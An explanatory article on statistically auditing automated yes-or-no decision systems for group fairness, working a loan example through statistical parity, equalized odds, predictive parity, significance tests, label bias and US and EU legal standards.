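# Testing an Algorithm for Group Fairness: Statistical Parity and Equalized Odds in a Subgroup Audit

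## What a fairness audit needs before it starts

A fairness audit checks whether a decision system treats groups of people differently by more than chance would explain or a stated tolerance allows. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts now rely on software that makes or recommends yes-or-no decisions about people, and an audit compares those decisions across groups, such as men and women or applicants under and over 25. Statistical research on this question flourished in the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but had largely died down by the end of the 1970s. It revived after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend.

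*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts a dispute over COMPAS in which both sides had figures to support them. ProPublica found that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind the program, answered that defendants rated high risk reoffended about equally often in both groups. ProPublica's figures covered people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's covered people rated high risk. So before running any test, an auditor has to decide what to count and work out how large a difference in that count chance alone could produce.

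### The system and the audit set

An audit tests a fixed system whose decisions the auditor can observe. A *decision* is the system's yes-or-no output for one person. The system *selects* a person when the output is yes, whether that helps the person (a loan) or harms them (a high-risk rating).

The auditor does not need to see inside the system. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) considers an outside auditor who submits applicant profiles to a credit approval system and notes which ones it approves. Some systems also reveal the score behind each decision, which can speed up an audit. But an audit of average scores is only a proxy for an audit of the decisions, since two groups can have different average scores and the same approval rate.

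*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes the usual audit. The auditor queries the system on inputs it has collected, computes the gap in selection rates, and passes the provider if the gap is no larger than the auditor will accept (the *tolerance*). The paper then measures how far a dishonest provider can manipulate this procedure. The system needs to stay fixed because the audit's result applies to real applicants only if they face the same system that answered the queries.

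The *audit set* is the auditor's data, with one row per person. Each row holds the system's decision, the person's group and, where the audit needs it, a label. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) calls such a data set an "audit trail", and its method requires nothing else. The rows must come from outside the system's training data, because a system can look more accurate on the cases it was trained on than on new ones.

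A *group* is any set of people the auditor can identify in the data by one or more attributes, even if the system does not use those attributes. Leaving an attribute out of the system does not guarantee fairness, because other features can predict it (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). For example, postcode may strongly predict race.

A *label* is the recorded true outcome that the auditor compares with a decision, such as whether a borrower repaid. Labels are harder to get than decisions. The COMPAS labels record whether a defendant reoffended within two years, so nobody could have known them on the day of the rating. Lenders have a worse problem because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

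### One table of counts

Suppose a system decides on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the auditor has a label for all of them. Each person falls into one of four cells, according to label and decision.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label, selected (true positive) | 400 | 240 |
| Positive label, not selected (false negative) | 100 | 60 |
| Negative label, selected (false positive) | 100 | 140 |
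| Negative label, not selected (true negative) | 400 | 560 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Positive" and "negative" describe the decision, and "true" and "false" record whether it matched the label. Each rate in the audit divides one part of a column by a larger part of the same column.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | positive labels ÷ everyone | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
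| Selection rate | selected ÷ everyone | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 380 / 1,000 = 38% |
| True positive rate | selected with a positive label ÷ all with a positive label | 400 / 500 = 80% | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| False positive rate | selected with a negative label ÷ all with a negative label | 100 / 500 = 20% | 140 / 700 = 20% |
| Share of the selected with a positive label | selected with a positive label ÷ all selected | 400 / 500 = 80% | 240 / 380 = 63% |

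The base rate describes the people, and the system's decisions do not affect it in this table. The other four rates depend on those decisions. Auditors often call the true and false positive rates the error rates, although strictly the error rate for people who are actually positive is the false negative rate. This is 100% minus the true positive rate, or 20% in both groups.

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion *oblivious* if it depends only on how often each combination of decision, group and label occurs, and not on which features the system used or how it used them. All four criteria below are oblivious. With two groups, two labels and two possible decisions, there are eight combinations, and the first table gives the count of each in a sample.

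### Four criteria

$D = 1$ means the system selects a person, and $Y = 1$ means the person's label is positive. $P(D = 1 \mid A)$ is the probability that the system selects a person, given that the person is in group A.

*Statistical parity* requires equal selection rates:

$$P(D = 1 \mid A) = P(D = 1 \mid B).$$

The example does not satisfy statistical parity, since the rates are 50% and 38%. The formula contains no $Y$, so an auditor can check the criterion without labels. Statistical parity has many other names, most commonly demographic parity. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists that name along with independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness, but Chouldechova cautions that writers sometimes use "equal acceptance rates" and "group fairness" in other senses.

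*Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(D = 1 \mid Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 \mid Y = y, B) \quad \text{for both } y = 1 \text{ and } y = 0.$$

The example meets equalized odds, with rates of 80% in both groups for $y = 1$ and 20% in both for $y = 0$. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the term, define it as independence between the decision and the group given the label, so once the label is known, the group doesn't help predict the decision. Chouldechova's "error rate balance" requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, which is equivalent for yes-or-no decisions.

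*Equal opportunity* keeps only the half of equalized odds that concerns people with a positive label:

$$P(D = 1 \mid Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 \mid Y = 1, B).$$

In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. It requires nothing about people who would default. The example meets it, and would still meet it if the system had selected 280 of group B's negative-label applicants instead of 140. The false positive rate in B would then be 40%, however, and equalized odds would fail. Pitsiorlas and colleagues abbreviate equal opportunity as "EO", which could also stand for equalized odds, so anyone who sees "EO" in an audit has to check which one it means.

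*Predictive parity* requires that the people selected have a positive label equally often in each group:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 \mid D = 1, B).$$

Northpointe invoked predictive parity for COMPAS. The example does not satisfy this criterion, at 80% against 63%. The formula resembles the one for equal opportunity, but with $D$ and $Y$ swapped. Equal opportunity concerns the proportion of people who would repay who got loans, whereas predictive parity concerns the proportion of people who got loans who repaid.

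So the same 2,000 decisions meet two of the criteria and fail the other two. Such conflicts are generally unavoidable when base rates differ. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness.

### From a gap to a test

The four definitions concern true probabilities, which nobody observes. Hardt and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside, reasoning that an analyst can estimate the eight numbers very accurately when groups and labels are reasonably balanced. An auditor with a few hundred people in a group can't assume that accuracy.

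In the example, the raw gap in selection rates is 12 percentage points. That figure is exact for the 2,000 applicants, and an auditor concerned only with them would have nothing to test. Usually, though, the auditor is concerned with everyone the system will decide on, and the 2,000 are only a sample of them. Another 2,000 applicants would probably have given a different gap. Even if the system selected both populations at exactly 44%, two samples of 1,000 would have identical selection rates less than 2% of the time. An auditor can treat a gap as evidence of a difference between the populations only after comparing it with the gaps that chance produces.

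The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the auditor tries to reject with data. In the example, this claim is that the system selects both populations at the same rate. An auditor who accepts some difference instead tests the weaker claim that the gap is no larger than a chosen tolerance.

A *test statistic* is a single number that measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. For two rates, the version in Penn State's statistics course divides the observed gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

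$$z = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1 - \hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.38}{0.0222} \approx 5.4.$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes, $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the observed selection rates, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate in the two groups combined, $880/2{,}000 = 0.44$. The formula pools the groups because they share one rate under the null hypothesis.

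The *p-value* is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions behind the calculation were true. For a $z$ of 5.4 or more in either direction, it is below one in ten million. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) stress in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found this misreading widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

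The "other assumptions" can be the weak point. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes among them the assumption that nobody chose which result to report based on its p-value. An auditor who computes gaps for several metrics and publishes only the most striking one violates this assumption.

The *level* of a test is the cut-off for the p-value. The auditor fixes it before seeing the data, commonly at 5%. At that level, the auditor in the example rejects the null hypothesis when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the system's true selection rates were equal, about 5% of audits like this one would still produce a false alarm, meaning the auditor would reject a true null hypothesis.

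*Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular gap exists. If the true selection rates were 50% and 38%, an audit with 1,000 people in each group would detect the difference more than 99.9% of the time, but an audit with 100 in each group would detect it only about 40% of the time. When a group is very small, a test may detect only the most extreme treatment. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a system turns down half of the whole population, it must turn down at least nine members of a group of ten before a test at the 5% level can show that the group is at a disadvantage.

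A *confidence interval* is the range of true gaps that a test at the chosen level would not reject. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 7.7 to 16.3 points. Its standard error uses the two groups' separate rates because, as Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas* explains, the interval does not assume that the rates are equal. The 95% means that, over many valid audits, 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap.

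The interval also shows the size of the gap, which a p-value does not. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates statistically detectable disparities from unacceptable ones. With a large enough audit set, a gap of half a percentage point would give a tiny p-value, but few auditors would object to a gap that small.

In a small audit set, by contrast, a large gap can fail to reach statistical significance. Suppose each group had 100 members and the system selected 50 and 38 of them. The gap is still 12 points, but now $z$ is 1.7, the p-value is about 0.09, and the interval runs from roughly −2 to 26 points. The auditor can reject neither equality nor a gap of 25 points. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes issuing a "certificate of fairness" when the interval contains zero. This system would receive one, and sampling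 fewer people would make it easier to get. Certifying the system on this basis means inferring from a large p-value that the null hypothesis is true, which Greenland and colleagues list as a common error.

An observed gap of zero still needs an interval around it. In the running example, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but these rates are based on the 500 people in A and 300 in B who have positive labels, and the 95% interval for their difference extends 5.7 points either side of zero. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits of equal opportunity need considerably larger samples than audits of statistical parity, because only people with a positive label count towards them. The 2,000 applicants in this example are too few to show that the two true positive rates differ by less than 3 points.

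## Choosing which metric to audit

The 2,000 loan decisions in the example meet equalized odds but fail statistical parity, so the choice between these metrics determines the result of the audit. The auditor should therefore choose before looking at the data, and should base the choice on which people in the two groups have an equal claim to a loan.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) puts this in terms of benefits. Let $w_{dy}$ be the benefit to a person who receives decision $d$ and has label $y$. Suppose a loan is worth the same to an applicant whether or not they go on to repay it, so $w_{11} = w_{10} = w_1$, and a refusal costs everyone the same, so $w_{01} = w_{00} = w_0$. If the lender selects a share $s$ of a group, the group's average benefit is

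$$w_0 + (w_1 - w_0)\,s.$$

As long as the weights are the same in both groups, the averages are equal if and only if the selection rates are. Statistical parity thus follows from the view that everyone has an equal claim to a loan. An auditor who thinks only people with the same label have equal claims does the calculation separately for people who would repay and people who would default, and arrives at equalized odds.

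### Statistical parity

An outsider can audit statistical parity on the day a system launches, years before anyone knows who repaid or reoffended. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends statistical parity when the labels are unreliable or a regulation calls for it. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) write in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks include it because it needs no labels.

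Statistical parity exposes discrimination through stand-ins for race such as postcode, because approval rates will differ between groups whether or not the auditor knows which feature is responsible. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues show in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that under exact statistical parity, learning the decision about a person reveals nothing about their group.

In the same paper, Dwork and colleagues explain why equal selection rates are not enough. Suppose the lender keeps its 500 approvals in group A, of which 400 repay, and picks 500 people from group B by lottery. The base rate in B is 30%, so about 150 of them will repay and 350 will default. Both selection rates are 50%, so the lender passes. But applicants who would repay have an 80% chance of a loan in group A and a 50% chance in group B. The lender can also cite group B's 70% default rate later as grounds for refusing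 its members, which Dwork and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention a variant in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates and the firms take less care to invite the best ones.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Hardt and colleagues point out that it can arise when a lender has little training data on one group. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018) describes how the problem reinforces itself. If courts release more women than men, the system learns from more women, predicts less accurately for men, and so releases the wrong men.

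A system that makes no mistakes can also violate statistical parity. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only the applicants who would repay, which is 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a 20-point gap. Hardt and colleagues say such a predictor can hardly count as discriminatory. Enforcing parity when groups repay at different rates can also be expensive. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, they calculated what a lender could earn under different constraints. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%.

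Whether an auditor should count a gap that comes from base rates depends on the purpose of the audit. Past discrimination may be why one group has less savings and repays less often. An auditor of access to credit may want to record that gap even though the lender did not cause it, while an auditor of the lender's own conduct may not. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining base rates before relying on statistical parity. The advice is sound, but it requires labels, which statistical parity was supposed to make unnecessary.

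*Conditional* statistical parity is a compromise. It requires equal selection rates among people who share some legitimate characteristic $L$, such as an income band:

$$P(D = 1 \mid L = l, A) = P(D = 1 \mid L = l, B).$$

Deciding what counts as legitimate is difficult. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its black employees. An auditor who compared promotion rates only among diploma holders could have found no gap. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal.

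### Equalized odds

Equalized odds allows selection rates to differ between groups as far as the labels account for the difference. The lender with perfect foresight passes whatever the base rates, and the lender with the lottery fails. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain the intuition that two people who go on to behave the same way should receive comparable treatment. If defendants who never reoffend get higher risk scores in one group than in another, their behavior doesn't justify the difference.

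Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives a lender a reason to collect better data. A lender that predicts poorly for a small group may find it unprofitable to improve, and members of that group are wrongly refused loans as a result. Equalized odds requires the lender to treat every group as badly as the one it predicts worst, so its poor predictions reduce its own profit. This is also why equalized odds cost the lender in their case study more than twice as much as equal opportunity.

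An auditor has to state which outcome counts as positive before using either criterion. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, whereas Hardt and colleagues define it by true positive rates. These definitions can be equivalent. If the positive label is "would default" and the positive decision is "refuse", the false positives are people who would have repaid but were refused a loan. Equal false positive rates under that coding are the same as equal true positive rates under the coding in this example, where "would repay" and "approve" are positive.

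Neither metric shows why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two invented lenders. One scores applicants on their financial record and a feature that stands in for their group, such as the language they speak at home. The other scores applicants on wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects whether they repay. Many people would call the first practice profiling and the second ordinary lending. Yet Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that scores, labels and groups occur together in the same proportions in both cases. Both lenders therefore fail equalized odds by the same amount, and no test that uses only this data can tell them apart. To do that, an auditor would have to find out what the features mean.

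### When the label is wrong

Equalized odds assumes that the label is correct. In criminal justice the label is usually an arrest or a conviction, because nobody records crimes that the police miss. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the error in such labels *label bias* and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

Using arrests to measure reoffending can make a system that meets equalized odds appear to violate it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants each contain 400 people who will reoffend. In each group, the system rates 300 of those 400 as high risk, along with 120 of the 600 who won't reoffend. It meets equalized odds when measured against what people actually do. Now suppose the police arrest half of group A's reoffenders and 80% of group B's, regardless of how the system rated them.

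| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| People the police rearrest | 200 | 320 |
| True positive rate, by rearrest | 150 / 200 = 75% | 240 / 320 = 75% |
| False positive rate, by reoffending | 120 / 600 = 20% | 120 / 600 = 20% |
| False positive rate, by rearrest | 270 / 800 = 34% | 180 / 680 = 26% |

When the audit measures reoffending by rearrest, the system seems to treat group A unfairly. The police watch group A less closely, so more of its reoffenders escape arrest, and those whom the system rated high risk are counted as false positives.

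The opposite error, passing an unfair system, is worse. A system that predicts rearrest perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so it passes equalized odds. But if police rearrest 80% of group B's reoffenders and only 50% of group A's, the system rates those same shares as high risk. Its decisions then reproduce the bias in policing, and more rearrest data would not reveal it.

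Some labels measure the outcome of interest more accurately than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that arrests for violent crime match the racial mix of offenders that victims describe, whereas minorities who commit drug offences are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offences. An auditor of a risk tool can therefore use violent rearrest as the label instead of any rearrest, though this leaves fewer positive labels. In lending, the label is closer to the truth because lenders care about missed payments themselves. The definition of default still matters, because in the credit-score data of Hardt and colleagues, a score of 620 corresponds to an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan.

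### When the label is missing

Labels often exist only for people the system selected, such as a bank's borrowers. In the running example, the lender would have labels for only 500 people in group A, of whom 400 repaid, and 380 in group B, of whom 240 repaid.

If the auditor calculates equalized odds using only data on people who received a loan, the system passes automatically, because the share selected is 100% among both those who repaid and those who defaulted, in both groups. The auditor can still use these data to audit predictive parity, which concerns only the people selected.

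The true positive rate depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which is missing from the data. In group B the rate is 240 divided by the number of applicants who would have repaid. Anywhere from none to all of the 620 rejected applicants might have repaid, so the rate is between 28% and 100%. For group A the range is 44% to 100%. Without more information, the auditor can't tell which group has the higher rate.

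An auditor can narrow the range in three ways, each of which adds an assumption. The auditor can find an outcome that exists for rejected applicants too, as Hardt and colleagues did by using credit bureau records of default on any account. The auditor can also use a period in which the outcome becomes visible. ProPublica counted reoffending during a defendant's first two years out of custody, although Corbett-Davies and Goel note that detention may itself make people more likely to reoffend. Finally, the auditor can use differences between human decision-makers. When a lenient judge releases a defendant whom a strict judge would have detained, the outcome helps to estimate what similar detained defendants would have done.

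### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Even with perfect labels, some researchers deny that equalized odds measures fairness. Their case starts from what a sensible decision-maker would do. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Detention has a cost $c$, and it brings a benefit $b$ if the defendant would otherwise have committed a violent crime. If the probability of that crime is $r$, detention is worth its cost when $r b \ge c$, that is, when

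$$r \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

A judge who uses the cut-off holds everyone to the same standard, regardless of group. With a cut-off of 25%, the judge accepts detaining four people to prevent one crime.

A single cut-off still produces unequal error rates. In an expanded version of the same paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give the example of diabetes screening, where doctors might screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%), and this rule selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. The false positive rates are 79% and 67%, so the rule fails both statistical parity and equalized odds. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some relatively high-risk Asian Americans would then miss a useful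 test, and some low-risk white Americans would be tested unnecessarily.

Two groups held to the same cut-off can have different error rates because an error rate averages over everyone above the cut-off, including people far above it, while a double standard would show up only among people close to it. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that maximizes benefit exactly meets statistical parity or equal false positive rates. A test on a large enough audit set would therefore reject exact equality for nearly any well-run system.

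Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the argument about incentives. Using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, they measured how well a risk model ranked defendants within each race, as the probability that it scores a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. Guessing would give 0.5. The model's figure was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, even though black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They then averaged the scores of low-risk and high-risk black defendants together. The false positive rates became equal only when the figure for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, so an auditor who rewards equal false positive rates would have favored a model that discarded information.

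Equalizing the rates with better information would require two cut-offs. Starting from a single cut-off of 25%, Corbett-Davies and Goel find that the least harmful pair is 17% and 31%, with the stricter 17% applied to white defendants. One sentence in the paper reverses the two, which contradicts its explanation. They argue that black communities would also be worse off, since much violent crime happens within communities and the laxer cut-off would release more high-risk people.

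The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in 2021 and argued that most group criteria are not necessary for fairness. In his example, a system predicts whose coin will land heads. It is given each coin's true probability of heads, predicts heads when that probability is above 50%, and ignores which of two rooms a person is in. It seems to treat everyone fairly. Room A holds fifteen people with 60% coins and five with 20% coins, while room B holds ten with 70% coins and ten with 30% coins. On average, ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal.

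| Expected rate | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 75% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 30% |
| Share of the selected who get heads | 60% | 70% |

The system fails statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar conclusion about equal false positive rates, and adds that people who speak of a "trade-off" between fairness measures assume that each one captures something important.

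Hedden's critics accept his coin example and concede that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system. But in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argue that the criteria remain relevant, and may even be necessary, for some of the most widely used systems. The main difference between coins and people is that Hedden's system reads the true probability off each coin, while a lender or court has to estimate it for each person from whatever data it has, and may estimate it less accurately for some groups.

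Critics of error-rate comparisons give examples of this themselves. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about 55% of the time, compared with about 65% for men with the same score, so a single cut-off holds women to a harsher standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel also describe a bank that tries to refuse black applicants by scoring everyone on postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. Applicants with the same score default equally often whatever their race, and the bank applies one cut-off, but it turns away creditworthy black applicants who live in poor areas. An audit of equal opportunity could detect this, because these refusals lower the true positive rate for black applicants, while an auditor who checked only that the cut-off was uniform would miss it.

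In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error comparisons on different grounds. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act towards them. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. An unequal ratio, in her view, gives important reasons to suspect unfairness, though she does not say it is itself unfair. A system can meet equalized odds and still have unequal ratios. In the loan example, both groups have false positive and false negative rates of 20%, but group A has 100 false positives and 100 false negatives, while group B has 140 and 60. The ratios are equal only if the auditor divides the error rates instead of the counts.

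Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects to the whole framework, arguing that most definitions of bias take the decision-maker's interests as the standard and treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. He would study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. The objection is strongest in lending, where the cut-off that maximizes a bank's profit need not be the best one for borrowers. It is weaker in diabetes screening, where the patient bears most of the burdens and gets most of the benefits.

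For an auditor, much of this dispute depends on what an audit result is meant to establish. The coin and screening examples refute the claim that a fair system must have equal error rates, but they do not refute Hellman's weaker claim, which is enough reason for an auditor to investigate further. After finding a gap, the auditor can ask for the underlying scores, check whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group, and find out whether the system ignored information that would have separated good risks from bad ones.

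### What the law counts

US law points towards auditing selection rates. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, established in *Griggs*, an employment practice that harms a protected group can be illegal whatever the employer intended. But as Corbett-Davies and Goel stress, the law prohibits only unjustified disparities. If Duke Power had shown that the job required a diploma, the gap would have been legal.

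The *four-fifths rule* comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the running example, 38% divided by 50% is 76%, so an employer with those figures would fall below the threshold. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

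Auditors often read too much into the four-fifths rule. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, an article in a Georgetown law journal, points out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination and calls it a crude test that flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones. Because the rule uses the ratio of selection rates, it can rank gaps differently than the difference between rates does. Rates of 90% and 75% pass with a 15-point gap, while rates of 2% and 1% fail with a one-point gap. The rule is also meant for employment. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, notes that US credit discrimination law does not adopt it, and that accepting gaps below 10 points is only a common research convention. When selection harms people, as with a prediction of default, a ratio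 *above* one is unfavorable to the disadvantaged group.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an audit that makes this kind of comparison. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's rules require the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that output scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark and does not require auditors to check whether the people selected later did the job well.

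Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order cannot repeal the 1991 statute that wrote disparate impact into employment law, so private plaintiffs can still sue. Cities and states can also still enforce their own rules. Employers therefore face less risk from federal agencies over unequal selection rates, but some risk remains.

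Legislators have shown less interest in error rates. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it never passed.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not specify a fairness metric. For high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, it requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and to document the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. Under strict conditions, it also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, since they often need this data to form the groups they compare. Under the 2024 text, most of these duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an auditor needs to check the amendments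 for the date that applies to a system. European discrimination law already applies in the meantime. Tolan describes indirect discrimination under that law as an apparently neutral rule that leads to different outcomes for protected groups, so selection rates are again the natural starting point.

An auditor working to a legal standard will usually start with selection rates, and will need labels to judge whether a gap between groups is justified.

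| The auditor's question | Metric | Data needed | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system select each group equally often? | Statistical parity | Decisions and groups | A lottery in one group passes, and a perfect predictor fails if base rates differ |
| Does it do so among people alike in some legitimate respect? | Conditional statistical parity | The same, plus the characteristic | It hides discrimination that works through the characteristic |
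| Do people with a positive label have the same chance of selection? | Equal opportunity | Decisions, groups, and labels for selected and rejected people | It ignores people with a negative label, and biased labels distort it |
| Do people with the same label have the same chance of selection? | Equalized odds | The same as for equal opportunity | Biased labels distort it, and one fair cut-off can fail it |
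| Do selected people have a positive label equally often? | Predictive parity | Decisions, groups, and labels for selected people | It leaves out everyone whom the system wrongly rejected |

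## Writing either metric as the same test statistic

Whichever metric the auditor chooses, the calculation has the same shape: average some quantity over a group, then compare the average with a target. Cherian and Candès call the difference the group's *disparity*:

$$\varepsilon(G) = E[L \mid G] - \theta.$$

Here $L$ is a number the auditor records for each person, such as 1 if the system selects them and 0 if it doesn't. $G$ is the group, $E[L \mid G]$ is the average of $L$ over its members, and $\theta$ is the target. According to Cherian and Candès, nearly every definition of group fairness fits this formula. To switch metrics, an auditor changes $L$, $G$ or $\theta$ and can keep the rest of the procedure.

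The formula describes everyone the system will decide on, so the auditor has to estimate the disparity from the audit set:

$$\hat\varepsilon(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} L_i - \hat\theta,$$

where $|G|$ is the number of group members in the audit set and $\hat\theta$ is the target, which the auditor usually has to estimate too. Dividing $\hat\varepsilon(G)$ by its standard error gives a test statistic like the $z$ of 5.4 in the loan example.

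### Filling in the formula

The table shows what goes into the formula for each criterion, with the results for the 2,000 loan applicants in percentage points.

| Criterion | $L$ for each person | Who belongs to $G$ | Target $\theta$ | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 1 if selected, 0 if not | The whole group | Overall selection rate, 44% | +6 | −6 |
| Equal true positive rates | 1 if selected, 0 if not | Members with a positive label | Overall true positive rate, 80% | 0 | 0 |
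| Equal false positive rates | 1 if selected, 0 if not | Members with a negative label | Overall false positive rate, 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive parity | 1 if the label is positive, 0 if not | Members whom the system selected | Share of all selected people with a positive label, 72.7% | +7.3 | −9.6 |
| Calibration within groups | Label minus score | Members with a particular score | 0 | Needs scores | Needs scores |

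For predictive parity, the auditor averages the labels and uses the decisions to choose whom to include.

Calibration applies to systems that output a probability. A score is *calibrated* if 70% of the people who score 70% have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. Suppose 100 members of group B score 70% and only 60 of them repay. Then $L$ is 0.3 for the 60 and −0.7 for the other 40, so its average is −0.1, a disparity of −10 points. The auditor repeats this for every score in every group.

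$L$ can also measure things other than a yes-or-no decision. Cherian and Candès audit a system that outputs a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. $L$ is 1 if the range contains the true value, and the target is fixed at 0.9. In another of their examples, $L$ is the squared error of a numerical prediction and the target is 0.

The test has to look for disparities in the direction that harms the group. Cherian and Candès look for groups with too many false positives in the COMPAS data by testing whether $\varepsilon(G)$ is above 5 points, because a high-risk rating harms the defendant. In lending, the harmed group has a negative disparity, so the same test would miss group B. The auditor can fix this by setting $L$ to 1 for people the system refuses. Group B's refusal rate is 62%, compared with 56% overall, so its disparity becomes +6 points.

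### Error rates are selection rates in part of the data

Statistical parity and both error rates use the same $L$. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, observe that an audit of false positive rates is an audit of statistical parity on the people with a negative label, so an auditor can delete every row with a positive label and run the statistical parity audit on the rest. Deleting the rows with a negative label instead gives the audit of true positive rates. In the loan example this leaves 800 applicants who would repay, and the system selects 400 of 500 in group A and 240 of 300 in group B. Kearns and colleagues prove their auditing results for statistical parity and get the false positive versions as a corollary. They call equal false positive rates "equal opportunity", the name Hardt and colleagues gave to equal true positive rates.

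Equalized odds therefore consists of two disparities. Let $G_1$ be the members of the group with a positive label and $G_0$ those with a negative label. Cherian and Candès summarise the pair by the larger absolute value:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{odds}}(G) = \max\big(|\varepsilon(G_1)|,\ |\varepsilon(G_0)|\big).$$

An auditor can flag the group if either disparity exceeds the tolerance, but can certify it only if both are within the tolerance. The auditor runs two tests and so has to divide the chance of error between them.

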